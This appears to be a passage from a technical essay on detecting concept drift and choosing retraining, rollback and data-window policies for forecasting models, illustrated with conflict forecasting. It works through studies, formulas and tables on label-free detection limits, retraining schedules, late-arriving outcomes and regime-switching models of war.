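2. The inputs as a whole have the same distribution before and after the change.

Anything calculated from the inputs therefore also has the same distribution before and after the change, including the decision to raise an alarm. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, it still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm each month under the new commander, which is no better than raising alarms at random at the same rate. More data or a better algorithm would not change this. Tan and colleagues state the same limit, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*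 (Solozobov, 2026) cites a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues that confirmed it for detectors that use no outcomes.

Sanderink gives a version that also covers inputs that change a little. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the chance of an alarm when there has been a change and the chance of no alarm when there hasn't. If δ is the total variation between the distributions of the inputs before and after, then

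best possible balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ. Suppose the share of countries with protests happens to rise from 20% to 22% when rebel strategy changes. With one month of data from 190 independent countries, δ is about 0.27, so the best detector's detection rate is at most about 27 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. After a year of data, the limit is 76 points. Even a detector that reached the limit would be responding to the rise in protests, so it would raise the same alarm if protests rose and rebel strategy stayed the same.

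The second premise applies to all the inputs together, so it can fail even when each input's own distribution stays the same. If each country has protests as often as before, but they now break out in many countries at once, the joint distribution has changed and a detector could pick that up.

Two experiments illustrate the argument but add little evidence for it. Sanderink shuffled the correct labels of 10,000 images in 95 ways without changing the images. The model's average loss varied from 0.46 to 16.26, yet every method that used only the images had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for telling good batches from bad. The same methods had scored at least 0.98 on the damaged images. Solozobov added artificial drift to 1.37 million loans from the Lending Club, an American lender. When the drift altered only who repaid, none of the label-free measures changed. Both results were certain in advance,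 as Sanderink acknowledges, because the inputs were identical. They show that the problem affects all label-free methods, but not how often such drift happens in practice.

### Uncertainty as a warning signal

Sanderink's main test uses share prices. A model ranks up to 100 American AI-related companies each day by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. Its skill, the median rank correlation between forecast and actual returns, fell from 0.091 in 2016–2023 to 0.017 over the following 14 months. A second model estimates how wrong each company's rank is likely to be. These estimates are of some use for single companies, with a correlation of 0.19 with the actual errors. A high average across companies, however, was only a weak sign that the whole ranking was failing that day, with an AUC of 0.55 over 1,865 days.

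The argument about inputs offers one explanation. The second model learned how large the errors for each kind of company were on average, across all past market conditions. If conditions change in a way the inputs don't reflect, its estimates stay where they were. Averaging over many companies doesn't solve this, and it doesn't remove much noise either, because companies in one sector rise and fall together. If *N* estimates each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, their average has variance

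σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

With 190 countries and a correlation of 0.1, the average is only as precise as one from about ten independent countries.

The share-price test supports the theory less strongly than the image test supports the arithmetic, partly because nobody can confirm that the inputs stayed the same when the ranking failed. On the same daily target, signals based on past outcomes had an AUC of 0.51, no better than average uncertainty. They did much better at identifying days when the latest completed 20-day results were good, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.53 for average uncertainty. But those results overlap from day to day and have a correlation of 0.87 with the previous day's, so a running average of past results has a large built-in advantage. The study is also a historical simulation by a single researcher, on companies chosen with hindsight.

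### Ways around the argument

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks concept drift can be detected early has to reject one of its premises. The most common reply is that concept drift rarely happens without a change in the features as well. Whatever changes the behaviour of armed groups, such as a coup, a drought or a peace deal, usually changes prices, protests or news coverage too. This helps only if the cause of the drift also changes some monitored feature at about the same time, and by more than that feature normally varies.

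Sanderink's data give this reply mixed support. In early 2024, when the inputs had also shifted, average uncertainty identified bad days with an AUC of 0.75, though over only 84 days. Across the whole period, only 16 of the 39 breaks in the ranking's performance followed 20 days of above-average input drift. About half would have done so by chance, so input drift did not generally predict breaks.

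In conflict forecasting, the reply is plausible for upheavals that everyone can see. It is much less plausible for a deliberate change of strategy, because a group planning a surprise has good reason to avoid disturbing the indicators its enemies watch. News coverage might still contain signs of the change, so a model that uses news topics has a better chance of detecting it than one that uses only prices and protests.

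Conflict models usually include past violence as a feature, so outcomes become inputs within a month or two. In the rebel example, recent attacks used to appear alongside high food prices, but after the new commander takes over, they appear alongside low prices. Testing each feature separately would still find nothing, because high prices and attacks are each as common as before. MMD or a classifier trained on both features could detect the new combination. But this method still relies on outcomes, so it can't detect the change until the attacks are recorded.

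Another approach is to add an assumption about which changes are possible, since inputs alone cannot show whether a model still forecasts well. If the change is assumed to be a label shift, the share of warnings determines the base rate. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is assumed to be fixed, as in D3M, unfamiliar inputs are the main danger, and disagreement between models is a reasonable way to look for them. These assumptions are defensible in some fields. For example, a hospital that starts treating older patients can expect the same symptoms to mean roughly what they did before, at least for a while.

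In conflict forecasting, both assumptions rule out the possibility that a new commander changes a rebel group's strategy. A more suitable assumption might be that rebel groups change strategy only when their leadership changes. Concept drift would then appear as a change in an input, which an operator could detect by monitoring leadership changes. But the inputs cannot test this assumption, and the monitoring would raise no alarm if an existing commander changed strategy.

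The most dependable remedy is to obtain some outcomes. In the rebel example, suppose an analyst knew that the group followed either the old pattern or the new one. After seeing outcomes for ten months with high prices and ten without, the analyst could identify the right pattern about 95% of the time, compared with 50% from inputs alone. Twenty months is a long wait, but the analyst could learn faster if the group followed the same strategy in several provinces and attacked in each fairly independently. An organisation could also pay researchers to record attacks in a few districts before the official data come out. These early records would help with forecasts for the current month, but not for next year.

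Part of an outcome can also be known early. Sanderink's ranking forecasts returns over 20 days, but the returns over the first five are known 15 days sooner. A CUSUM on these five-day results detected breaks with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for a CUSUM on the full 20-day results, at similar false-alarm rates. In the development data, 21 breaks had no unusual input drift before them. The CUSUM on the five-day results detected ten of these, and the one on the full results detected five. When both detected a break, the one on the five-day results detected it a median of 25 trading days sooner.

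This works because the first five days are part of the 20-day return, and every company has a return every day. The first month of a twelve-month conflict forecast is also part of its outcome, but most countries have no outbreak that month. A few early outbreaks would reveal a large general rise in risk, but little about one group's new strategy and nothing about a change that affects only the later months, such as a peace agreement that is likely to fail after half a year.

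### Alarms for harmless change

Input tests are also prone to the opposite error, raising an alarm for a change that does the model no harm. They test whether two distributions are identical, so with enough data they will detect differences too small to matter. The finer-grained version of conflictforecast.org has 65,000 grid cells, so the 5% Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold for comparing two months is 0.0075, and a shift of one percentage point in a feature's distribution would cause an alarm. Because neighbouring cells resemble each other, chance differences will also exceed the threshold far more than 5% of the time.

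Solozobov cites Eck and colleagues (2022), who ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on models in use in a supply chain. Every test was highly significant, but none of the changes detected mattered in practice.

Some features used to forecast conflict are certain to drift. In a country at peace, the number of months since the last armed conflict goes up by one every month, and in most countries the population grows. A classifier could use these features to tell recent months from older ones, triggering a drift alarm even if the danger of war had stayed the same everywhere. Operators can avoid some of these alarms by leaving such features out of the test, or by testing the model's outputs, which these features affect only if the model responds to them.

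Another option is to set a minimum size for the change. Banks often use the population stability index, which divides a feature's values into bins and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A common rule raises an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2. Unlike a significance test, the index does not become more sensitive as the amount of data grows. But the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it harms the forecasts. If the share of countries with protests doubled from 20% to 40%, the index would be 0.196, just below the limit, whether or not the model's forecasts for protest months were still right.

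Combining several signals doesn't necessarily help. Solozobov's system merges four measures, two based on the index and two on the model's confidence, into a single severity score. Over the 11 years of loans, ordinary changes in the applicants eventually pushed the score to its maximum, so it could not rise further in response to the artificial drift, although the separate measures still responded. Sanderink tried raising an alarm whenever either input drift or past results looked bad. False alarms rose from 11% to 18%, and in a wider search over ways of combining the two signals, the median gain in warning time was zero days.

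Part of the trouble in the loan test came from comparing every later period with the same early one. An operator can instead compare each month with the previous year, so that old changes stop causing alarms. But slow drift may then never cause an alarm, because each year's data look much like the previous year's, even when they look nothing like the training data.

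## What a drift alarm proves, and when to retrain

Every drift detector compares one set of data with another, and its result depends partly on which data the operator chooses. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that this makes drift detection "ill-posed", a mathematical term for problems that lack a unique and stable solution.

An operator wants to know whether the process behind the data has changed, but a detector can only compare samples from two time windows. If the process was changing throughout a window, that window's sample mixes conditions from different times and may describe none of them well.

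Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The true difference between start and end is 10. If a detector splits the record in the middle, the older half averages about 2.5 and the newer half about 7.5, so the difference appears to be 5. Moving the split towards the end brings the newer average closer to the current value, but the older window then covers almost the whole rise and its average goes up too, so the difference is still 5. A detector that compares only the last ten steps with the ten before them finds a difference of 1. The split in the middle can also make it look as if something happened at step 50, although the mean rose at the same rate throughout.

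Their other objection is that nobody can check the alarms, because real data streams come without a record of when the process changed. Researchers therefore insert artificial changes or take better forecasts as a sign that the detector found real drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that forecasts can improve even if every alarm is false. A detector that raises many alarms causes frequent retraining on recent cases, which can help when neighbouring cases resemble each other.

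"Ill-posed" seems too strong for the question of whether anything has changed. In the example the mean did change, so a detector that raised an alarm would be right. If observations are independent, ADWIN rarely cuts a window whose mean has stayed constant, so its alarm is evidence of a change. The criticism is fair for the questions the operator needs answered next, which an alarm leaves open: when the change began, how large it is and which old cases still resemble the present.

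### Detectors against scheduled retraining

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested whether detectors are useful in practice by running 22 methods on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather records and typing patterns. Each method predicted a case before learning the right answer. The team paired four detectors, one of them in two versions, with two simple classifiers: naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. The software discarded the classifier and started a new one at every alarm.

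These are the median ranks across the 11 streams, where 1 is best and 22 is worst. The detectors D3 and IBDD use only the inputs.

| When the classifier starts again | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 13 |
| On a fixed schedule | 12 | 13 |
| At a DDM alarm | 14 | 9 |
| At an ADWIN alarm | 16 | 12 |
| At a D3 alarm (logistic regression version) | 15 | 10 |
| At a D3 alarm (Hoeffding tree version) | 9 | 9 |
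| At an IBDD alarm | 10 | 11 |

Random forests without any detector did much better. Two were retrained at fixed intervals, every 50 cases on most streams. The one retrained on all past cases had a median rank of 3, and the one retrained on only the latest cases had a rank of 4. Two other forests learned from each case as it arrived. The one that uses detectors to replace failing trees ranked 2, and the one without detectors ranked 3.

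Learning after every case is an advantage, so the team reran the test with all four forests updating equally rarely. The forest trained on all past cases was the most accurate on eight streams, and the forest trained on the latest cases was the most accurate on the other three. On a stream of forest-cover types, the accuracy of the forest with built-in detectors fell from 89% to 70%. Repeating the last answer is right 91% of the time on that stream, so much of the forest's earlier success probably came from being updated with the previous answer.

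Gower-Winter and colleagues ask what purpose a detector serves if keeping all the data and retraining works best. Their results give a partial answer. All ten pairs of detector and classifier ranked better than the same classifier without restarts, and seven of the ten ranked better than the same classifier restarted on a schedule. A stronger classifier beat them. On one stream, a forest trained on the first 100 cases and never updated was right 91% of the time, while naive Bayes did no better than 61% with any of the detectors. The experiment did not compare a forest retrained at alarms with the same forest retrained equally often on a schedule, a comparison that would settle the question. The researchers say they don't consider drift detection pointless, but want it to show where and how data change, instead of only that a change has occurred.

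Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, made a fairer comparison, using the same kind of Hoeffding tree throughout. On 13 streams, they compared retraining after every 2,700 cases with retraining whenever ADWIN raised an alarm. They scored each method by counting correct predictions and subtracting one for each retraining. The schedule scored higher on seven streams and the detector on six, which is close to a tie, especially as 12 of the streams come from only five original datasets. The detector's clearest benefit was on a stream of poker hands with no known drift, where the schedule triggered 379 retrainings for no gain in accuracy and the detector triggered none.

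A detector can therefore prevent useless retraining, but this matters only if retraining takes a lot of computing or work. Refitting a random forest to a table of country-months takes little computing. For a conflict forecaster, the larger burden is probably checking the new model and explaining to users why a country's probability has moved when nothing has happened there. conflictforecast.org and VIEWS already refit on a schedule, so neither needs an alarm to trigger refitting.

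### When old data are still worth keeping

Discarding a classifier at every alarm makes sense only if training on the older cases does more harm than good. Those cases can still help on balance even when the change is real and the operator knows exactly when it happened.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the current mean of a monthly series from ten years of data, and the mean changed a year ago. Only 12 of the 120 observations come from after the change. If the forecaster averages those 12, the estimate is right on average but noisy, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, in units of the noise variance. Averaging all 120 reduces the noise but pulls the estimate towards the old mean by 108/120 of the change. For a change of λ standard deviations of the noise, the expected squared error is

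(0.9λ)² + 1/120

The last column of this table gives the smallest error possible for a forecaster who knows the size of the change and gives old months less weight than new ones:

| Size of the change | All 120 months | Last 12 months | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| A fifth of a standard deviation | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.031 |

After the larger change, using all the data more than doubles the error. After the smaller one, it halves it. In this setting, dropping the old months beats keeping them at full weight only when

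λ² > 1/(old months) + 1/(new months)

With 108 months of old data and 12 months of new data, dropping the old data is justified only if the change, λ, exceeds about 0.3 standard deviations. A change of 0.5 standard deviations justifies dropping it after five months of new data, and a change of 0.2 only after 33.

*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2011) provides the formulas for the best weighting. After a single change, they give all the old observations one weight and all the new ones another. In the example, a new month should count 28 times as much as an old one after the larger change, but only about five times as much after the smaller one. Old months would still make up 63% of the total weight after the smaller change because there are so many of them.

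Dropping old data only when a test shows a significant difference between the two periods makes matters worse if the change is small. If the noise is normally distributed, a test at the 5% level detects a change of a fifth of a standard deviation only about 10% of the time. In nearly all of those cases, noise has made the change look at least three times as large as it is. After an alarm, the average of the last 12 months therefore has an expected squared error of about 0.27, while the average of all 120 months still has an error of 0.041. The alarm is correct, because the mean did change, but dropping the old data multiplies the error by more than six. After the larger change, the same test raises an alarm 38% of the time, and dropping the old data then roughly halves the error.

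*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that, for regression models, including data from before a change makes a forecast more biased but can make it less variable. The best share of older data is larger when the change is small or recent, and when the noise has increased since the change. If the older data are much noisier than the new data, it may be best to drop them. The proofs assume that past shocks to the outcome do not affect the features, which is false for a conflict model that uses past violence as a feature. The paper also reports simulations without this assumption.

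The simulations show that the trade-off is hard to use when the date and size of the change are unknown. In series of 100 observations with a small change after the 25th, a standard method placed the change at the 16th on average. When a large change came after the 75th, the method placed it at about the 62nd. Choosing the best window from these estimates usually gave slightly worse forecasts than using all the data after the estimated date. Averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths worked better than estimating a date when the change was small, but estimating the date generally worked better when the change was large.

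Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich ran into the same difficulty with real data. They forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, while gradually reducing the weight of older observations, without dating any break, worked well.

Later research has not produced a standard solution. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* concludes that no fully satisfactory way to choose the window seems to exist. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) offers a method for economic models that condense many series into a few, and allows for the error from condensing them. In simulations, the method was nearly as accurate as using the full sample when nothing had changed, and reduced the typical error by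 at least 28% when something had changed.

Choosing a window also brings back part of the original problem. The method in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) checks whether an estimate from a longer window fits recent data nearly as well as one from a shorter window. In an example with 500 observations and a change halfway through, it drops the older half if a quarter of the squared difference between the two halves' averages exceeds a threshold. This still compares two windows, but it has the advantage of measuring the loss from keeping old data, not just whether the data differ.

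### Correcting forecasts when outcomes arrive late

Test-time adaptation methods leave the fitted model mostly unchanged and make small corrections as new outcomes arrive, so they need neither an alarm nor a full refit. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, object that many tests of these methods let the model learn from outcomes that would not exist yet. If a model forecasts the next 24 hourly values and learns from all 24 actual values one hour later, 23 of them are still in the future.

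The researchers changed the published code of four methods so that they could use a complete outcome only after the whole forecast period had passed. When they added further delay, they shortened any partial outcomes to match. They then compared each method with the same fitted model left unchanged. Two of the five datasets, ETTm1 and ETTh2, are standard series from electricity transformers. The figures are changes in mean squared error at the shortest realistic delay, so a positive number means the corrections made the forecasts worse.

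| Dataset | TAFAS | COSA | PETSA | DynaTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | −8% | −33% | −1% | −60% |
| ETTh2 | +1% | +26% | +5% | +8% |
| Weather | +0.1% | −1% | +20% | +6% |
| Electricity | +1% | +16% | +39% | +15% |
| Traffic | −0.5% | −0.3% | +11% | Not run |

On ETTm1 the corrections clearly helped, except for PETSA's, whose gain was significant in only one of three runs. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant improvement was 0.5%, by TAFAS on traffic, and TAFAS did worse than the unchanged model there when outcomes arrived later. COSA's 26% increase in error on ETTh2 could be chance, but when outcomes took four times as long to arrive, its error was about 55% higher than the unchanged model's, and that difference was significant in every run.

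Ignoring the delay before outcomes are known can reverse the result of a test. One simple method corrects each forecast by a running average of recent errors. In one test on ETTh2, it seemed to beat a forecast that repeats the last observed value when it could use outcomes from the future. Without those outcomes, its squared error more than doubled and it did worse than that forecast.

Late outcomes also make it risky to switch between models according to their recent record. Fentazi and colleagues ran several correctors side by side and always used the one with the lowest error on completed forecasts. On ETTh2 this gave an error of 2.75, compared with 1.29 for a simple model left alone, because the software kept using a corrector after it had begun to fail. Blending forecasts was safer. A method called ELF-mix combines a second forecast with the original model's, giving more weight to whichever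 has had smaller errors, so it gradually returned to the original model as the second forecast got worse. The researchers report that their own corrector, which lacked such a safeguard, became harmful on ETTh2 at longer delays.

The audit covers one type of neural network and dense, regular measurements, so its percentages don't apply to forecasts of war. The delays were also short. The longest on ETTh2, an hourly series, was four days in a test of more than 16 months. A 36-month conflict forecast probably carries a greater risk of correcting for conditions that have already passed.

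### Retrain, alert or roll back

Scheduled retraining, retraining at an alarm and running corrections all respond to possible trouble by changing the model. An operator can also ask a person to investigate, or go back to an earlier model if a new one turns out worse. Sadeghian and colleagues combine these responses in one set of rules:

- **Retrain** if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have known outcomes, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.
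- **Alert a person** and keep the current model if there is an alarm but the other conditions for retraining don't hold. A smaller fall in accuracy or suspicious input data can also lead to an alert without an alarm.
- **Roll back** to the old model if the new one fails a trial. The new model first handles a fifth of cases until 300 of them have outcomes, then all cases until another 600 do. It fails if it does clearly worse than the old model, does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or receives input data that look corrupted.

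After a rollback for corrupted data, the rules forbid retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a time limit has passed. Without this pause, the software might fit one model after another to a broken feed.

The researchers scored each policy by its correct predictions minus the costs of its actions, with the cost of a retraining expressed as a number of wrong predictions. These are the average ranks of six policies over the 13 streams, with 1 as the best:

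| Policy | Retraining costs 1 error | 100 errors | 200 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a schedule | 1.77 | 2.92 | 4.00 |
| Retrain at every alarm | 2.15 | 2.69 | 3.15 |
| Retrain at every alarm, with trial and rollback | 3.38 | 3.31 | 2.69 |
| Full set of rules | 3.65 | 3.42 | 2.96 |
| Never respond | 4.46 | 3.77 | 3.54 |
| Alert only | 5.58 | 4.88 | 4.65 |

Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that the full set of rules would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler policies. It did worse on most streams when the penalty for each retraining, measured in errors, was low. Its relative position improved as the penalty rose, but at 200 errors the differences in rank between all six policies could be due to chance. On four streams, the full rules beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no response within a certain range of penalties. On the forest-cover stream,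 for example, that range was about 146 to 1,706 errors.

"Alert only" necessarily comes last because nobody in the simulation acts on the alerts. The policy makes the same predictions as never responding, and the alerts also count against it. The experiment therefore cannot show how useful an alert is when a competent person investigates it.

The trial was the most disappointing part. Removing it, which also removed the possibility of a rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams when each retraining was counted as one error. The trial had rejected many new models that would have done better than the old ones. It didn't help even in a test designed to show its value, in which the researchers subtly corrupted airline data. The full rules scored about 301,500, compared with 327,300 for plain retraining at every alarm. They did avoid some needless retraining. On one stream with an artificial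 change, they triggered two retrainings before the change, compared with 17 under plain retraining, though some of those may have been responses to real drift in the original data.

These scores count every error equally, so they are of little use to an organisation for which one very bad month would matter more than many small errors. The researchers planned to measure directly how much harm the trial prevents for each bad model, but stopped because some streams were too short.

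If the rules were applied to conflict forecasts for 190 countries with a twelve-month label delay, each cycle of retraining and trial would take about 75 months. The cycle involves three separate waits for outcomes, one before retraining and one in each stage of the trial, and the researchers' formulas require a training window of at least 7,600 country-months. If 2% of country-months had an outbreak, the first 300 cases of the trial would contain only about six outbreaks, too few to show which model is better.

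Conflict forecasters could shorten the trial by running both models on every country, because they can score unpublished forecasts too. They would still have to wait at least a year for the outcomes. By contrast, within days of an alarm, a person can check whether a feed of battle deaths has broken or UCDP has changed a definition, and repair the records before the next scheduled refit uses them.

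## Drift, regime change and rare events: what separates them

If someone investigates an alarm and finds that every feed works and no definition has changed, then something in the world caused it. The right response depends on whether the cause was drift, a regime change or a rare event.

Suppose a model gives each of 40 similar countries, all at peace, a 2% chance of war in the coming year, and a war breaks out in one of them. At least four explanations are possible:

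- The outbreak was a rare draw from a stationary process, meaning one whose probability rules do not change over time. The 2% was right, and events with a 2% chance do happen.
- The country moved from one regime to another. A regime here is a persistent state with its own dynamics, such as peace or full war, and has nothing to do with who governs. The model already allows for such moves.
- Gradual concept drift had been making countries like this one more dangerous for years, while the model kept forecasting 2%.
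- A structural break changed the rules of the process itself, for instance because a foreign power that had kept two sides apart withdrew. Wars may now start, spread or end in ways that the training data don't contain.

A war can be both a rare draw and a move between regimes, if the outbreak was unlikely and the fighting now continues because wars usually do. Otherwise the explanations lead to different forecasts and different responses:

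| Explanation | What should happen next | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare draw | New wars break out at the old rate | Keep the model |
| Move between known regimes | Fighting persists in this country, and the risk elsewhere stays as forecast | Keep the fitted rules and update the country's current state |
| Gradual drift | Similar countries also have more outbreaks than forecast, and the gap grows | Refit, with more weight on recent years |
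| Structural break | Errors of a new kind appear wherever the new rules apply | Widen the stated uncertainty at once, and refit when there are enough new cases |

Refitting immediately after a structural break achieves little because the record contains almost no examples of the new dynamics. Dropping the old data doesn't add any, and it makes the estimates noisier, as described earlier.

The outbreak itself is weak evidence for any of the four. War in this particular country would be three times as likely if the true risk had tripled to 6%, which alone would favour drift or a break, but peace in the other 39 countries would be less likely. Exactly one outbreak among 40 independent countries has a 36% chance if the risk is 2% and a 21% chance if it is 6%, so the full record slightly favours the old model. Three or more outbreaks in a year would be stronger evidence that the risk had risen,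 with a 5% chance at the old risk and a 43% chance at the tripled one.

### When the surprise is the size of a war

Sometimes a model gives a reasonable chance of war but badly underestimates how many people will die. A rare draw is a more plausible explanation than it may seem, because war sizes have heavy tails. This means that the chance of exceeding a given size falls slowly as the size grows, so extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve.

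The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the 1940s that war sizes roughly follow a power law. Under a power law, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is proportional to

x^−(α − 1)

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimates the power-law exponent α at 1.53 for wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, a war with at least ten times as many deaths is still about 30% as likely (10^−0.53). To show how strange such distributions are, Clauset imagines Americans' heights following a power law with the same average as now. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

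When α is below 2, the theoretical average death toll is infinite. In practice, the average never settles as the record grows, because sooner or later one war outweighs all the earlier ones. If the power law holds at such sizes, about three in ten record-breaking wars will have at least ten times the previous record death toll. The power law must fail at some size, since no war can kill more people than are alive. Still, a death toll far above anything in the training data is poor evidence that the process that produces wars has changed.

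### Models that switch between regimes

Markov-switching models describe a process that moves between regimes according to fixed probabilities. James Hamilton made them a standard tool of economics in 1989 with a model in which American output switches between expansion and recession. For war and peace, a transition matrix might look like this:

| | Peace next year | War next year |
|---|---|---|
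| Peace now | 98% | 2% |
| War now | 25% | 75% |

Each row lists the chances for a country in that state. A war has a 25% chance of ending each year, so wars last four years on average. To forecast further ahead, the software adds the probabilities of each possible sequence of states. A country at war now has about a 57% chance of being at war in two years, which is the chance that the war continues throughout (75% × 75%) plus the chance that it stops and another begins (25% × 2%). The figure falls to 43% after three years and 11% after ten. Whatever state a country starts in, its chance of being at war approaches 7.4%, the share of time that countries spend at war in the long run.

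When war breaks out, updating the current state raises the forecast of war for the following year from 2% to 75%, without any change to the matrix. The matrix doesn't show which of 40 peaceful countries will go to war, or when. In *From newswire to nexus*, Croicu and von der Maase (2025) likewise say that no model that relies on past patterns of violence can predict when new conflicts will appear.

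In Hamilton's model, nobody observes the regime directly, so the software has to infer it. Suppose deaths from fighting occur in 10% of years under the peace regime and 90% of years under the war regime, and a country was certainly at peace last year. If deaths occur this year, the probability that it has entered the war regime is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16%

A second year with deaths raises it to 58%, and a third to 88%. Before that third year, the software cannot confidently distinguish a new war from a few bad years under the peace regime.

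The simple matrix also unrealistically treats all countries at peace alike, whether their last war ended a year ago or a century ago. In *The Currents of Conflict*, von der Maase (2025) reviews research on "conflict traps", in which war leaves behind weapons, grievances and poverty that make another war more likely. The effect shrinks each year but may still be noticeable 25 years later. Developers can allow for it by adding states or by letting the transition probabilities depend on features such as the months since the last battle death.

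Observed Markov models avoid the guesswork about hidden regimes by defining each state directly from the data. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, build on a version by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius. They use UCDP's monthly deaths in state-based conflict from January 1990 to July 2025 to define four states:

- Peace: no deaths this month or last month
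- Escalation: deaths this month but not last month
- War: deaths in both months
- De-escalation: deaths last month but not this month

"War" is a broad label here, since a month with a single death qualifies. In the average matrix for the 86 countries with a varied enough record to analyse, 10.5% of peace months are followed by a month with deaths. After a first month with deaths, a second follows half the time, and after two or more in a row, another follows 72% of the time. After only one month without deaths, they resume the next month 35% of the time.

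A model fitted in the usual way to one country's record gives zero probability to any transition that country has never made. Sweden had no deaths in any month, so such a model forecasts permanent peace with complete certainty, whether it has seen six months of data or 420. Basarkar and colleagues try to avoid this with conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible futures that should contain the real one with a stated probability. To build an 80% set for the next six months, the software tests every possible sequence of states:

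1. It adds the candidate sequence to the end of the country's history and estimates the transition probabilities from the combined record.
2. It cuts the record into blocks that begin with the candidate's final state, and shuffles them. Shuffling leaves the number of each kind of transition unchanged, so every order is equally likely if the process is Markov with fixed probabilities.
3. It scores how unusual the last six months look in each order, and rejects the candidate if its own ending is among the most unusual 20%.

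In a test on the 86 countries, with data up to December 2024, the sets contained the real sequence about as often as they should have, but they were large. In simulations with 64 possible six-month sequences, a 95% set contained 50 of them on average, compared with 34 for the usual method. Sweden's conformal set includes many violent futures, but it looks much the same after 420 months of peace as after six. Another 104 countries have similarly uneventful records. In these countries, where war would be most surprising, the usual method rules it out, and decades of peace barely change the conformal sets.

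The two methods also differ for countries in conflict. For Ethiopia and the Central African Republic, most sequences in the usual method's sets end in peace after a year, while most in the conformal sets end in conflict. Basarkar and colleagues consider the conformal sets more realistic. They may be, but the share of sequences that end in conflict is not a probability of conflict, because a set lists sequences without weighting them.

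Conformal prediction can allow for a transition that a country has never made, which helps with rare events. But its guarantee requires the transition probabilities to stay the same throughout the country's history and the forecast period, and a structural break changes them.

### Testing for a break at an unknown date

Economists test for a regime change by comparing a model fitted to the whole record with one that has separate parameters before and after a break. An ordinary significance test works if the analyst chose the break date in advance, but if they chose it by looking for the largest difference in the data, chance alone will often make the result appear significant.

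In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how to allow for this search. His test calculates the statistic for every candidate date and takes the largest value. When one parameter may have changed, that value must exceed about 8.7 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 3.84 for a date chosen in advance. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Their method finds the dates that minimise the total squared error, then tests whether adding another break would reduce the error by more than chance could explain.

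These tests need data from both sides of the break. The standard error of an estimated change in an average is

σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations before and after the break. With one observation after the break, the error can't fall below σ, even if the earlier record goes back a thousand years. One extreme month could equally well be the first under new rules or an outlier under the old ones.

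Analysts therefore commonly exclude the first and last 15% of the record from the search. In a yearly series from 1816 to 2007, the search would then miss any break after about 1978, including one at the end of the Cold War. A detector that runs continuously doesn't exclude these years, but it detects a break late because it also has little data from after the break at first.

Heavy tails also make the usual tests less reliable, because those tests depend on averages settling down as the record grows. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) tried many methods on simulated power-law data. Each series had 600 values and one change in the exponent α, from 2.05 to 2.55, halfway through. Most methods did not report exactly one change, and many reported more than ten false changes.

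The best method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It compares how the values are spread in different parts of the series and adds a penalty for each extra break. Only 32% of the changes it reported were within eight positions of the real one, or about three years in the historical record. It also reported many false breaks when nothing had changed. A version with a different penalty rarely did, but it was less accurate when there was a change. Fagan and colleagues therefore trust a date most when both versions find it.

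### Why one record fits several explanations

Suppose large wars arrive at random, once every 12 years on average. The chance of 36 years without one is e^−3, or about 5%. If the rate had halved, the chance would still be only 22%, so 36 quiet years favour the halved rate by about 4.5 to 1. That is useful evidence that the world has become safer, but it should not convince someone who had good reason to expect no change.

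The 5% also applies only to a period chosen in advance. At the old rate, a 200-year record has a 58% chance of containing a gap of at least 36 years. An analyst who tests a gap only after noticing it is likely to mistake an ordinary quiet spell for a break.

Changes in the rules for moving between regimes are even harder to establish, because a single country makes so few moves. If a country has had five outbreaks of war, one in the first half of its peaceful years and four in the second, the risk seems to have quadrupled. But if the risk had stayed constant, four or more of the five would still fall in the second half 19% of the time. Changes in how quickly wars end are no easier to detect. If a war's chance of ending each year fell from 25% to 10%, a war still going after six years would be a hint of the change, but 18% of wars would last that long at the old rate.

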